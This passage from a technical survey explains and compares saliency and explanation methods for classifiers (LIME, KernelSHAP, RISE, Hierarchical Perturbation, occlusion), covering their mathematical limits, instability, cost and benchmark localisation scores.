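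In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

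| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise in answers mentioning snow is more informative than the fall in trust. Trust could have fallen simply because people looked at the mistakes for longer, and the study had neither a group that saw the same pictures twice without explanations nor a good classifier that people should have trusted. But nearly everyone identified the specific fault after seeing the explanations.

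In both experiments, the faults were easy to recognise once an explanation showed them, because most people know that "Posting" is not a religious word and that snow is not part of a wolf. Subtler faults may be harder to recognise. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution methods helped real users find biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

### What a linear surrogate assumes

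LIME assumes that the presence or absence of the chosen features can express what the classifier responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the counterexample of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so the presence or absence of individual superpixels cannot explain the prediction.

LIME's default fill, which replaces each pixel in a superpixel with the superpixel's average, can completely hide a dependence on colour or brightness. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for a linear classifier, LIME's weight for a superpixel is the sum of the classifier's pixel weights, each multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its replacement. If the classifier simply adds up brightness, the default fill leaves the sum the same. Pixels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 2.0, and so do four pixels of 0.5. LIME then gives every superpixel a weight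 of zero, although brightness determines the whole score. With a black replacement, the same superpixel has a weight of 2.0.

The surrogate also assumes that the effects of the features roughly add up. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p superpixels, the replacement is black and the kernel is wide, each of those superpixels gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. It follows from their formula when all samples count equally.

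| Superpixels containing the shape | Weight of each | Sum of the weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring, because only the relevant superpixels receive weight and they share it equally. But the total weight shrinks quickly as p grows. When ten superpixels must all be visible, a random sample almost never keeps them all, so the classifier nearly always returns 0 and LIME has little to fit. Dividing an object into finer superpixels can therefore make the object disappear from the explanation, even though the classifier has not changed.

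Users can check for this problem by measuring how well the surrogate predicts the sampled scores, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest. A low R² means that the linear surrogate misses most of the variation in those scores. A high R² shows only that the surrogate fits the perturbed samples. The classifier can behave differently on ordinary inputs, so a surrogate that fits well can still be misleading.

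### What LIME converges to

With enough samples, random variation should cancel out and the weights should settle at fixed limits. Several researchers have calculated these limits to find out what LIME measures. For images and a very wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui obtain

w_j = 2 · (average score when superpixel j is visible − average score over all samples).

Each superpixel is visible in half of the samples, so this equals the average score with it minus the average score without it. In the two-word example, the average is 0.85 with the first word and 0.15 without it, a difference of 0.70, as before. RISE uses a similar average over random masks.

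If a classifier's score is the sum of two simpler models' scores, LIME's limiting weights for it are the sums of the limiting weights for those models. A user can therefore read the explanation of a random forest as the average of the explanations of its trees.

On smooth classifiers, LIME's results resemble integrated gradients, the averaged slopes that guide I-GOS. For each superpixel, Garreau and Mardaoui multiplied each pixel's averaged slope by the difference between the pixel and its replacement, then added up the results. They compared the five highest-ranked superpixels with LIME's top five using the Jaccard index (the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one). On small CIFAR-10 pictures, the index was 0.99 for a network with one layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, so the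 two lists typically shared two or three superpixels out of five. Random lists would score about 0.05. The similarity does not extend to decision trees or random forests, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

For tables of numbers, LIME divides each column into four ranges. An interpretable feature is 1 if the sampled value falls in the same range as the original value. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse a slightly simplified version of this method when the model being explained is linear. They prove that each column's weight is proportional to the model's slope for that column, and that columns the model doesn't use have weights close to zero when there are many samples.

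But the constant of proportionality differs between columns and depends on the kernel width. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight unused columns, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two slopes are equal in size. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second weight fell to zero while the first did not, so a user would conclude that the model ignores x₂. They also show that the surrogate's prediction at the original input is generally wrong even with unlimited samples, and they advise against reading much into the size of the weights.

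A later paper by the same two researchers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extends the analysis to the default software. Its results for linear models are again favourable. But LIME produces artefacts that may mislead when the regression model divides the inputs into regions and gives each a constant value, as decision trees do.

Changing the kernel width ν can even reverse a word's apparent effect. In one text that Mardaoui and Garreau tested, the word "came" had a negative weight at ν ≈ 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects. For an important decision, a user should at least rerun LIME with several widths and distrust any feature whose weight changes sign.

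The convergence proofs do not show that the usual number of samples is enough. For images, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with d⁷ · exp(4/ν²), and at the default width the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. But repeated runs with 1,000 samples came close to the predicted limits for the simple models that Garreau and Mardaoui tested, so this bound is very pessimistic.

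### Instability between runs

Two runs of LIME on the same prediction draw different samples and can return different explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines an explanation as stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies random sampling as the main source of instability.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest of 500 trees, trained on breast-cancer records. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and even their order varied. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found that two explanations of the same image had a Jaccard index below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples per run.

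Sampling error can make LIME rank superpixels differently from one run to the next. Suppose each superpixel is visible with probability ½, all samples count equally and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of each weight is 2 × 0.2/√1000, or about 0.013. If the true weights of two superpixels differ by 0.01, LIME will rank them in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. With 16,384 samples, this falls to about 1%. Some of this instability is harmless because the superpixels that change places have almost the same importance.

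Zhou and colleagues use a similar argument to choose the number of samples automatically. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, their method compares the two candidates that correlate best with the remaining error. It then tests whether the leading candidate would probably still lead with fresh samples. If the result is uncertain, it estimates how many samples would settle the question:

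new n = old n × (required z-score / observed z-score)².

If 1,000 samples give a z-score of 0.8 and 1.645 is required, the method increases the total to about 4,230 samples and starts again. The user also sets a maximum, because no number of samples can separate two features that matter equally.

Another variant uses only training examples near the input instead of random samples. It is stable, but *OptiLIME* warns that it may approximate the classifier badly where there are few training examples.

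Tan and colleagues blame very small sample weights for the instability. Their formula gives a sample with r missing superpixels a weight of exp(−r/σ²). At σ = 0.25, the weight is about 10⁻⁷ with one superpixel missing and about 10⁻⁷⁰ with ten of 20 missing, so the regression penalty outweighs the data. This argument holds for their kernel but not for the cosine kernel that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, in which a sample with half of its superpixels missing has a weight of 0.50.

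Their method, GLIME, builds the kernel into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally. They prove that it converges to the same limit as weighted sampling, but much faster. At σ = 1, it keeps each superpixel with probability 0.73, so the samples contain useful variation. At σ = 0.25, the probability is 0.9999999. Nearly every sample would then be the intact image, and repeated runs would agree only because their samples contained almost no variation.

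GLIME can also sample by adding small amounts of noise to the input instead of replacing superpixels. This removes the need to choose a replacement colour and keeps the samples closer to the original. But as the noise shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the plain gradient, which brings back the problem of saturation. With closer samples, the surrogate describes small changes more accurately but gives less information about the effect of removing a superpixel.

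### KernelSHAP's sample weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replace LIME's kernel with one that makes the fitted weights equal to the Shapley values. They require the weights and the constant to add up exactly to the classifier's score for the original input. They also require that a feature's weight not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Shapley values are the only weights that meet both conditions and give absent features zero weight. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that the conditions hold. In the equal-weight fit of the two-word example, the surrogate gives 0.95 for the full text instead of 0.9.

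KernelSHAP removes the penalty on complexity. If s of M features are present, the weight of the sample is

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and empty inputs, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. The table compares the two kernels for a text of five words, using LIME's default width.

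| Words kept | LIME's sample weight | KernelSHAP's sample weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Infinite |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | Infinite |

LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original. KernelSHAP gives a text with one word the same weight as a text with four, so its explanation is local only in the sense that it concerns one input. The explanation also depends heavily on the classifier's output for nearly empty inputs, which are among the least like the classifier's training data.

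For the two-word text, the surrogate must give 0.9 for both words and 0 for neither. The coefficients that best fit the other two scores are then 0.70 and 0.20, the same as with equal weights. With more than two features, the coefficients can differ. If a classifier returns 1 only when three words are all present, the equal-weight fit gives each word 0.25, while KernelSHAP gives each one-third.

Lundberg and Lee are right that LIME's kernel is a heuristic choice, and their conditions provide a principled alternative for dividing the whole score among the features. But those conditions don't make LIME's answer wrong for someone who wants to know how the classifier responds when most of the input remains.

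### Long texts, fine superpixels and large models

KernelSHAP and LIME can also fail because the classifier's outputs contain too little information about the features. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats each run of the classifier as a message sent over a noisy channel. If exactly k of d features matter, identifying them takes log₂ C(d, k) bits of information. The paper proves that if the runs can't supply that many bits, any method of sampling and fitting will identify the wrong set with probability approaching 1.

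For example, finding 5 important superpixels out of 50 takes 21.0 bits of information, and finding 5 out of 200 takes 31.2. If each run supplies at most 0.025 bits, the minimum is about 840 runs for the coarse division and 1,250 for the fine one, so a budget of 1,000 runs could be enough only for the coarse division. In experiments, Karakaya and Ercetin also found budgets at which an ideal method would succeed but the regressions behind LIME and KernelSHAP failed, so a better way of fitting the surrogate could help in some cases.

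The analysis treats the classifier's departures from linearity as random noise, although they are fixed properties of the classifier. It also counts an answer as wrong if any feature is wrong, which is stricter than most users need. Its practical advice is still sensible. If explanations vary between runs, using fewer and larger features may help more than changing the regression.

This matters for language models because their inputs can be long. Identifying 10 important words out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while identifying 3 important sentences out of 50 takes only about 14. A surrogate over sentences therefore needs less information, but it can't show which word in a sentence mattered. A language model also produces text instead of a single class score, so the user has to choose a number for LIME to explain, such as the probability the model assigns to its original answer when some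 sentences are removed, and this choice can change the explanation.

Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights the tokens it combines, is a natural alternative source of explanations for such models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives LIME's limiting weights for a text classifier that uses attention, and finds that they closely match the results of the default software. The weights differ considerably from gradient explanations of the same classifier. The paper considers it an advantage that LIME's weights can reflect when later stages of the network cancel the influence of a word that received attention. LIME can do this because it fits the surrogate to the final score. However, the derivation covers a simplified classifier, and large language models have many more layers in which words can interact.

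## Random masks and what each method computes on the same example

LIME runs the classifier on many randomly masked inputs and fits a linear model to the scores. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), by Petsiuk and colleagues, also uses random masks but averages the scores instead of fitting a model to them. A pixel counts as important if the score tends to be high when the mask keeps that pixel.

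### RISE step by step

For a 224 × 224 picture, the procedure has the following steps:

1. Make a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Set each cell to 1 with probability ½ and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. Each cell now covers about 32 × 32 pixels, and the values change gradually between cells.
3. Cut a 224 × 224 window out of the enlarged grid at a random position. This window is the mask.
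4. Multiply the picture by the mask, run the classifier and record the score for the class of interest.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.
6. At each pixel, multiply every score by that mask's value there and add up the results. Divide the total by the number of masks times the average mask value, ½.

The result estimates

S = E[score | pixel kept],

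where E[ ] means the average over random masks. Suppose four masks give scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pixel kept by the first two has an estimate of (0.9 + 0.7)/(½ × 4) = 0.8, and a pixel kept by the first and third has (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. Interpolation produces values between 0 and 1, so in practice step 6 counts each score in proportion to how visible the pixel was.

Petsiuk and colleagues start from a coarse grid because masking every pixel independently could create adversarial effects, and because there would be so many possible masks that a good estimate would need far more samples. The random window moves the cell borders between masks, so the map isn't tied to one fixed grid.

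In one of their examples, ResNet-50 gave a score for "cow" to a picture of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and they suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. RISE needs only a number to average, so they also applied it to a captioning model, using the probability of a word such as "horse" as the score.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, reports that grids coarser than about 6 × 6 give maps that settle quickly but are imprecise, while grids finer than 12 × 12 give noisy maps unless the user runs more than 10,000 masks. A mask that keeps or hides the whole picture carries no information. This almost never happens with the standard settings, but if each of 49 cells has only a 1 in 49 chance of being kept, about 36% of masks hide everything. Sakowicz excludes these uninformative masks and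 replaces the square cells with irregular polygons, which gives a modest improvement.

### Why RISE and a linear surrogate rank regions alike

RISE has no regression step, but under simple conditions its output contains the same information as a linear surrogate. Suppose the picture has d separate regions and a random mask keeps each region independently with probability p. Let z_i be 1 if the mask keeps region i and 0 otherwise. Let μ be the average score over all masks, and let S_i be the average over masks that keep region i.

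Fit the surrogate w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d by least squares, with equal weight on every sample and no penalty. Because the regions vary independently, each coefficient depends only on its own region:

w_i = (average score with i kept) − (average score with i removed).

The overall average combines the same two quantities:

μ = p · S_i + (1 − p) · (average score with i removed).

Subtracting this from S_i gives S_i − μ = (1 − p) · w_i, or

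S_i = μ + (1 − p) · w_i.

RISE therefore multiplies every coefficient by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so both methods rank the regions the same way. At p = ½, the coefficient w_i is also the Banzhaf value from game theory, the average change in score from adding region i, with every combination of the other regions counted equally.

Covert and colleagues point out that RISE, unlike the Banzhaf value, ignores the masks that hide a region when it scores that region. The formula shows that this does not affect how regions rank, but it gives an irrelevant region a value of μ, the average score, instead of zero. A value of 0.6 is therefore evidence for the class if μ is 0.3 and evidence against it if μ is 0.8. Subtracting μ from the map fixes this without extra runs of the classifier.

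The equality holds for the exact averages, but RISE is noisier when the number of masks is limited. Suppose a picture has 49 regions and the score is the share of ten of them that are visible. The exact RISE value is 0.55 for each of the ten and 0.50 for the rest. The standard error for an irrelevant region is about 0.006 with 8,000 masks, but about 0.024 with 500, which is roughly half the 0.05 difference between relevant and irrelevant regions. Dividing by the actual number of masks that kept the region, instead of the expected number, reduces the error at 8,000 masks to about 0.0025. A regression could recover this additive score exactly from 50 suitable masks, because it accounts for the effects of the other regions instead of treating them as noise. Real classifiers are not additive, so the advantage would be smaller, but fitting a regression to the masks already used for RISE takes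 almost no extra computation.

Averaging over many masks still makes both methods less sensitive than occlusion to irregularities in the classifier's output. For example, if each run has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a drop between two runs has an error of 0.07, while a coefficient fitted to 8,000 masks has one of about 0.001. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares how far errors in the outputs can change the attributions, assuming that every combination of features is available. Among methods that treat features symmetrically and keep each value within the range of that feature's actual effects, the Banzhaf value is the most robust by one measure and occlusion the least. By another measure, RISE's worst-case change is half that of the other methods, but this is not a real advantage at p = ½ because the differences between regions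 on a RISE map are also half as large.

### Where LIME departs from the equality

LIME's kernel gives more weight to samples that keep more of the input, and this can reverse the ranking of regions. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.8 if either of two dogs is visible, plus 0.2 if a lead is visible. With equal weights, the coefficient is 0.4 for each dog and 0.2 for the lead. With the software's default kernel and three regions, it is 0.18 for each dog and 0.19 for the lead. Occlusion gives 0 for each dog and 0.2 for the lead.

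These results form a series because occlusion values also come from a linear fit. Covert and colleagues prove that fitting the surrogate only to the intact input and the inputs with one feature missing gives exactly the occlusion values. Numerical tests in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* indicate that LIME approaches occlusion as its kernel narrows and the Banzhaf value as the kernel widens.

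The paper also finds that LIME's default settings are very close to the Banzhaf value for 10 to 25 features. Its image kernel is somewhat wider than the default described earlier, giving a half-masked picture a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.50. But the conclusion is plausible when there are many superpixels, because nearly all random samples then lack about half of them and so have similar weights.

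The sampling in the 2016 LIME paper also breaks the equality. It first draws how many features to keep, so a sample that keeps one feature probably keeps others too. Suppose either of two regions is enough for a score of 1, a third is irrelevant, and the number kept is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The average score is 0.67 overall but 0.83 when the irrelevant region is kept, because the useful regions are then more likely to be visible. A simple average would therefore assign importance to the irrelevant region, while the regression accounts for this correlation and gives it a coefficient of zero. RISE's maps have a similar problem because interpolation makes neighbouring pixels visible together, which spreads importance beyond the edge of an object.

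LIME can limit an explanation to K features. With independent regions and equal weights, this shortens the list without changing the remaining coefficients. But if two regions are equally important and K = 1, LIME shows only one of them, chosen at random, while RISE shows both.

### Three regions and three classifiers

Every method can be computed exactly on a picture with only three regions, A, B and C. Consider three classifiers that return either 1 or 0, where C never affects the output. The first returns 1 if A or B is visible, like the classifier in the two-dog photograph. The second returns 1 only if both are visible, as with the violin and the bow. The third returns 1 whenever A is visible.

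The surrogate uses equal weights, and both the surrogate and RISE use p = ½. The table's results for the learned masks hold if the search finds the best region and the size penalty only decides between masks with the same scores.

| Method | A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed | Only A matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
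| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Deletion mask | {A, B} | {A} or {B} | {A} |
| Preservation mask | {A} or {B} | {A, B} | {A} |
| Combined objective | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A} |

The RISE values come from counting masks. When A or B is enough, three of the four combinations of A and B give a score of 1, so the average is 0.75. Keeping A guarantees a score of 1, while keeping C leaves the average at 0.75. When both A and B are needed, only one of the four combinations gives a score of 1, so the average is 0.25, and keeping A raises it to 0.5.

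Occlusion handles the second and third classifiers correctly, but its map for the first is blank, as it would be for a classifier that ignores the picture. The surrogate finds A and B in both of the first two cases but can't show whether the classifier needs both or only one. It gives the same coefficients for a fourth classifier that adds 0.5 for each visible region. A poor fit would rule out that additive classifier, but it can't distinguish the first two, because R² is 0.67 for both.

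RISE distinguishes the first two cases by the absolute size of its values. A value of 1 for region A means that the score was always 1 when A was visible, so A is sufficient by itself. But software often rescales a saliency map to run from 0 to 1, which turns both maps into 1, 1, 0.

The ambiguity in the surrogate comes from the choice of p = ½. When masks keep each region with probability p, the coefficient of A is 1 − p if either region is enough and p if both are needed. With p = 0.8, the coefficients are 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. LIME's default kernel also separates the two cases when there are few regions. With three regions, it gives A and B about 0.23 each in the first case and 0.77 each in the second. If the same two regions are among 60 superpixels, the coefficients are about 0.49 and 0.51, so the distinction is almost lost.

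A single learned mask is ambiguous in a different way. A deletion mask of {A} could mean that only A matters or that B is needed too, and a preservation mask of {A} could mean that only A matters or that B would do just as well. Running both searches resolves this, because the deletion mask is larger if either region is enough, the preservation mask is larger if both are needed, and the two masks are the same if only A matters. The combined objective always returns every relevant region in this example, so it is good for finding all the evidence but doesn't show how the regions work together.

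Occlusion can also be run in reverse by adding one region at a time to an otherwise empty picture. This gives 1, 1, 0 for the first classifier and 0, 0, 0 for the second, so the two versions together distinguish the cases. But a nearly empty picture is very unlike the classifier's training data.

If a user already suspects that two regions matter, the simplest approach is to run the classifier on all four combinations of keeping and removing them, with the rest of the image unchanged. This shows whether either region is enough without the other, given what was used to replace the removed regions. The explanation methods are needed when the user doesn't yet know which regions to test.

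### Cost and speed

Published running times range from a fraction of a second to several minutes per picture. The table gives the year of each timing because the hardware and software differ. Cooper and colleagues measured the 2021 times on one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2060, averaging over 1,000 random examples for each dataset.

| Method | Work for one picture | Published speed |
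|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | One forward and one backward pass | 0.06 seconds (2021) |
| Masking network, Dabkowski and Gal | One forward pass after training | Over 100 pictures a second (2017) |
| Hierarchical Perturbation | Varies with the picture | Just under 1 second (2021) |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 classifier runs | 24 to 26 seconds (2021) |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 gradient steps for each area | 53 seconds (2021) |
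| LIME | About 5,000 classifier runs | About 10 minutes for Inception (2016) |
| Optimised mask, Fong and Vedaldi | 300 gradient steps | No comparable timing |

The LIME time is out of date. The RISE timing, with its default of 8,000 masks, implies about 320 classifier runs a second, so 5,000 runs would take about 16 seconds. This estimate excludes LIME's segmentation and regression, and it assumes a classifier about as fast as the ResNet-50 that Cooper and colleagues used.

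In Berman and colleagues' 2026 work on DNA, LIME took about 2,200 times as long per sequence as the trained explainer. The ratio may be different for photographs, but a trained explainer is still much faster once training is complete.

The total computation also includes training the masking network. One pass through Dabkowski and Gal's training pictures can take as many classifier runs as explaining about 63 pictures with RISE at 8,000 masks each, and training may need several passes. The network therefore saves a lot of computation when explaining thousands of pictures, but not when explaining a handful.

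The number of runs is also a poor guide to waiting time. RISE can process all its masks in parallel, because no mask depends on the result of another. Gradient steps must run one after another, so 300 steps on a single picture make little use of a large graphics card. If the classifier is a paid online service, the number of runs largely determines the price, and running them in parallel does not reduce it.

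Extremal perturbations are slow because Fong and colleagues repeat the optimisation for each of six areas. Cooper and colleagues note that fewer steps would speed up the method and fewer masks would speed up RISE, but either change would make the map noisier.

### Hierarchical Perturbation

Directed search is a compromise between checking every patch and sampling masks at random. It uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to hide next. For example, if one region out of 64 determines the whole score, hiding half of the remaining candidates each time finds it in 6 runs, while testing regions one by one can take dozens.

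Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe, by Cooper and colleagues, applies this idea to pictures without needing gradients. For a 224 × 224 picture, it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into 8 × 8 cells and consider every square of 2 × 2 cells. These 49 overlapping squares are 56 pixels wide.
2. Fill one square with its own average colour, run the classifier and record how far the score falls. Treat a rise as zero.
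3. Add the drop to the saliency map over that square, and do the same for the other squares.
4. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values on the map.
5. Halve the width of the cells and keep only the smaller squares that contain a value at or above the threshold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the cells reach the minimum size or no squares remain.

If the map ranges from 0 to 0.6 after the first round, the threshold is 0.3, and the search ignores areas that stayed below it. The printed stopping rule gives three rounds, with squares of 56, 28 and 14 pixels. Testing every square in all three would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 runs, so HiPe would need fewer runs than RISE even if it discarded nothing. The printed update formula seems to contain a mistake, because it adds the drop to the pixels outside the square, while the text describes highlighting the square itself.

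HiPe's main advantage is that the user doesn't have to guess the size of the important features. In a picture containing a small fork, HiPe marked the fork, while RISE and extremal perturbations did not. Cooper and colleagues suspect that those methods' settings suited larger regions. They chose the picture to show how much the maps can differ, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Like occlusion, HiPe handles redundant evidence poorly. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a joint effect of two separate regions, such as a microwave and an oven, because it hides only one place at a time. In the three-region example, it would give the same result as occlusion if each square covered one region. Redundant features that are close together cause less trouble because one of the 56-pixel squares may cover both. The map keeps the score drop from that round even if hiding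 each feature separately in later rounds has no effect.

Redundancy also removes the speed advantage. If none of the first squares lowers the score, the highest and lowest values are both zero, and so is the threshold. Every smaller square then passes, and HiPe makes all 1,235 runs to produce a blank map. In practice, the drops would probably differ slightly, and the search would follow the largest even if it was only noise, so it helps to check the size of the first-round drops before trusting the detail in the final map.

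A large square may also cover evidence both for and against the class, which can cancel out so that hiding the square barely changes the score. If the drop is below the threshold, HiPe never examines the smaller features inside. RISE can't miss a region this way because it samples the whole picture regardless of earlier results.

### How many runs an explanation needs

Directed search can make better use of each run, but every masking method needs enough runs to identify the important features. Karakaya and Ercetin's 2026 analysis gives different requirements for two kinds of explanation.

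If only k of d features matter, the number of runs has to grow roughly in proportion to k · log(d/k). For 5 important features, going from 50 candidates to 100 raises the minimum by only about a quarter. If the explanation has to give an accurate value for every feature, the number of runs grows at least in proportion to d, so doubling the features doubles the minimum. When each run takes a lot of compute, this is a good reason to ask only for the most important features. The limit also applies to methods that choose each mask after seeing earlier results, as HiPe does.

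Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on simulated classifiers. In the smallest test, two of 12 features mattered. An exhaustive search over all 66 pairs began to find the right pair reliably at about the number of runs predicted by the theory. The lasso needed more runs, and ordinary least squares needed even more.

Another test used a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated classifier that added up the brightness of the face, with some random noise. It fixed the budget at 300 runs and increased the number of superpixels. The explanation matched the face well when there were far fewer than 150 superpixels, but became much worse as the number approached 300 and eventually bore almost no relation to the face.

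The test does not support their conclusion that no method can recover the explanation beyond a certain resolution. A linear regression has one unknown for each superpixel, so it should struggle when there are about as many superpixels as runs. In theory, the minimum number of runs needed to find a few important features rises much more slowly. Dividing the face more finely also increases both the total number of superpixels and the number that are relevant, so the task changes in two ways at once.

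The result is more useful for regressions like LIME's, which should have at least twice as many runs as features and preferably many more. LIME's default of 1,000 samples easily meets this standard for a picture with 60 superpixels but falls short for one with 600. RISE has more than 160 masks for each of its 49 cells, so the noise in its maps probably comes more from simple averaging and irregular scores than from too little information.

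Extra runs cannot correct a surrogate of the wrong form. When Karakaya and Ercetin added interactions between pairs of features and removed all random noise, both regressions still selected wrong features once the interactions were strong enough. They tested this only with fewer runs than features, which makes the problem worse. But in the three-region example, even unlimited runs at p = ½ give the same coefficients (0.5, 0.5 and 0) for two classifiers that work in opposite ways.

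## How the methods score when tested

In the three-region example, the correct answer is known because the classifiers are written down. Nobody knows in advance which pixels produced a real network's score, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They compare maps with hand-drawn boxes, edit images according to a map and measure how the score changes, retrain or scramble the classifier, or construct images in which the evidence is known. Most of these methods' published scores date from 2017 to 2021 and concern the image networks of that period, so they are a weak guide to current classifiers.

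### Drawing a box around the object

Localisation tests check whether a saliency map can be used to locate the labelled object. The researcher keeps the pixels whose saliency is above a threshold and draws the tightest box around them. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. Localisation error is the share of images that fail this test.

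This rule favours maps that cover whole objects. A rectangle entirely inside the true box has to fill more than half of it to pass. If a classifier recognises a dog by its head, and the head takes up 20% of the dog's box, a map that marks only the head fails.

The table shows results for GoogLeNet on the ImageNet validation images. Dabkowski and Gal measured the masking network and the two fixed boxes. The other figures are the best that Fong and Vedaldi obtained for each method. Excitation backpropagation traces the class score backwards through the layers, treating each unit's contribution as a probability.

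| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Masking network | 36.9% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 38.7% |
| Plain gradient map | 41.7% |
| Optimised mask | 43.1% |
| Centred box covering half the image | 46.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5% |
| Occlusion | 48.6% |
| Box around the whole image | 59.7% |

Occlusion and Grad-CAM did worse than the fixed centred box, which benefits from ImageNet's habit of showing the main object in the middle.

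The thresholding rule also affects the ranking. Fong and Vedaldi tried three rules, which keep either pixels above a fraction of the map's highest value, the top pixels that together hold a given share of the map's total, or pixels above a multiple of the map's average. They tuned each rule on separate images. Depending on the rule, the error ranged from 41.7% to 46.0% for the plain gradient and from 38.7% to 46.1% for excitation backpropagation. The optimised mask's error ranged only from 43.1% to 44.0%, so it beat the gradient under one rule and lost to it under another. The masking network used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it did not benefit from tuning.

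The masking network's 6.2-point lead over the optimised mask has several possible causes. The network's combined objective favours regions that cover more of the object. It received the correct class name, whereas Fong and Vedaldi suppressed the five most probable classes together in this test and used a size penalty ten times the usual one. It had also learned in training what the objects look like. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their masks to be competitive, because a deletion mask is optimised to find the smallest important part, or a misleading clue outside the object.

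Dabkowski and Gal compare their best error, 36.7% for ResNet-50, with the 34.3% of a VGG network trained on true bounding boxes. Their masking network was trained without boxes, so this is a good result for finding objects. It is much weaker evidence that the masks explain the classifier, because Żołna and colleagues' classifier-independent masks had a similar error.

Localisation errors from different papers are also hard to compare. In Dabkowski and Gal's test, the centred box had a lower error than the whole image (46.3% against 59.7%). When Phang and colleagues scored the same two baselines, the centred box, which covers half the image, had the higher error (68.1% against 50.9%). They used 50,000 images held out from the ImageNet training set, and their scoring may have differed too. Since even the ranking of these fixed baselines changed, a difference of a few points between two papers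 means little.

Phang and colleagues also used pixel average precision, which avoids the choice of a single threshold by comparing the map with an outline of the object at every threshold and combining the results into one score (higher is better). They trained three masking networks for a fixed classifier, each with a single objective. The network with the worst localisation error, 41.2%, had the best pixel score, 64.2, while the other two scored 47.9 and 55.8. The two measures use different image collections, but both are meant to show how well a map locates objects.

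### The pointing game

The pointing game score is the share of maps whose highest point falls on an object of the requested class. The test needs no threshold, and a map that marks only a dog's face can pass. But the test ignores the rest of the map, so a sharp outline of the dog and a single bright dot on its nose get the same score.

Fong and Vedaldi played the game with GoogLeNet on about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects in each. Occlusion scored 44.50% and the optimised mask 37.49%, the reverse of their order in the localisation test. The plain gradient scored 36.40%, and choosing the centre of every image scored 27.93%.

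The difference between the datasets probably explains part of the reversal. COCO contains many small objects, for which the optimised mask often fails to form a clear region. The mask optimisation also starts from a circle in the centre of the image, which suits ImageNet better than COCO. On difficult images, where the requested class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least two classes are present, occlusion scored 36.45% and the mask 30.64%.

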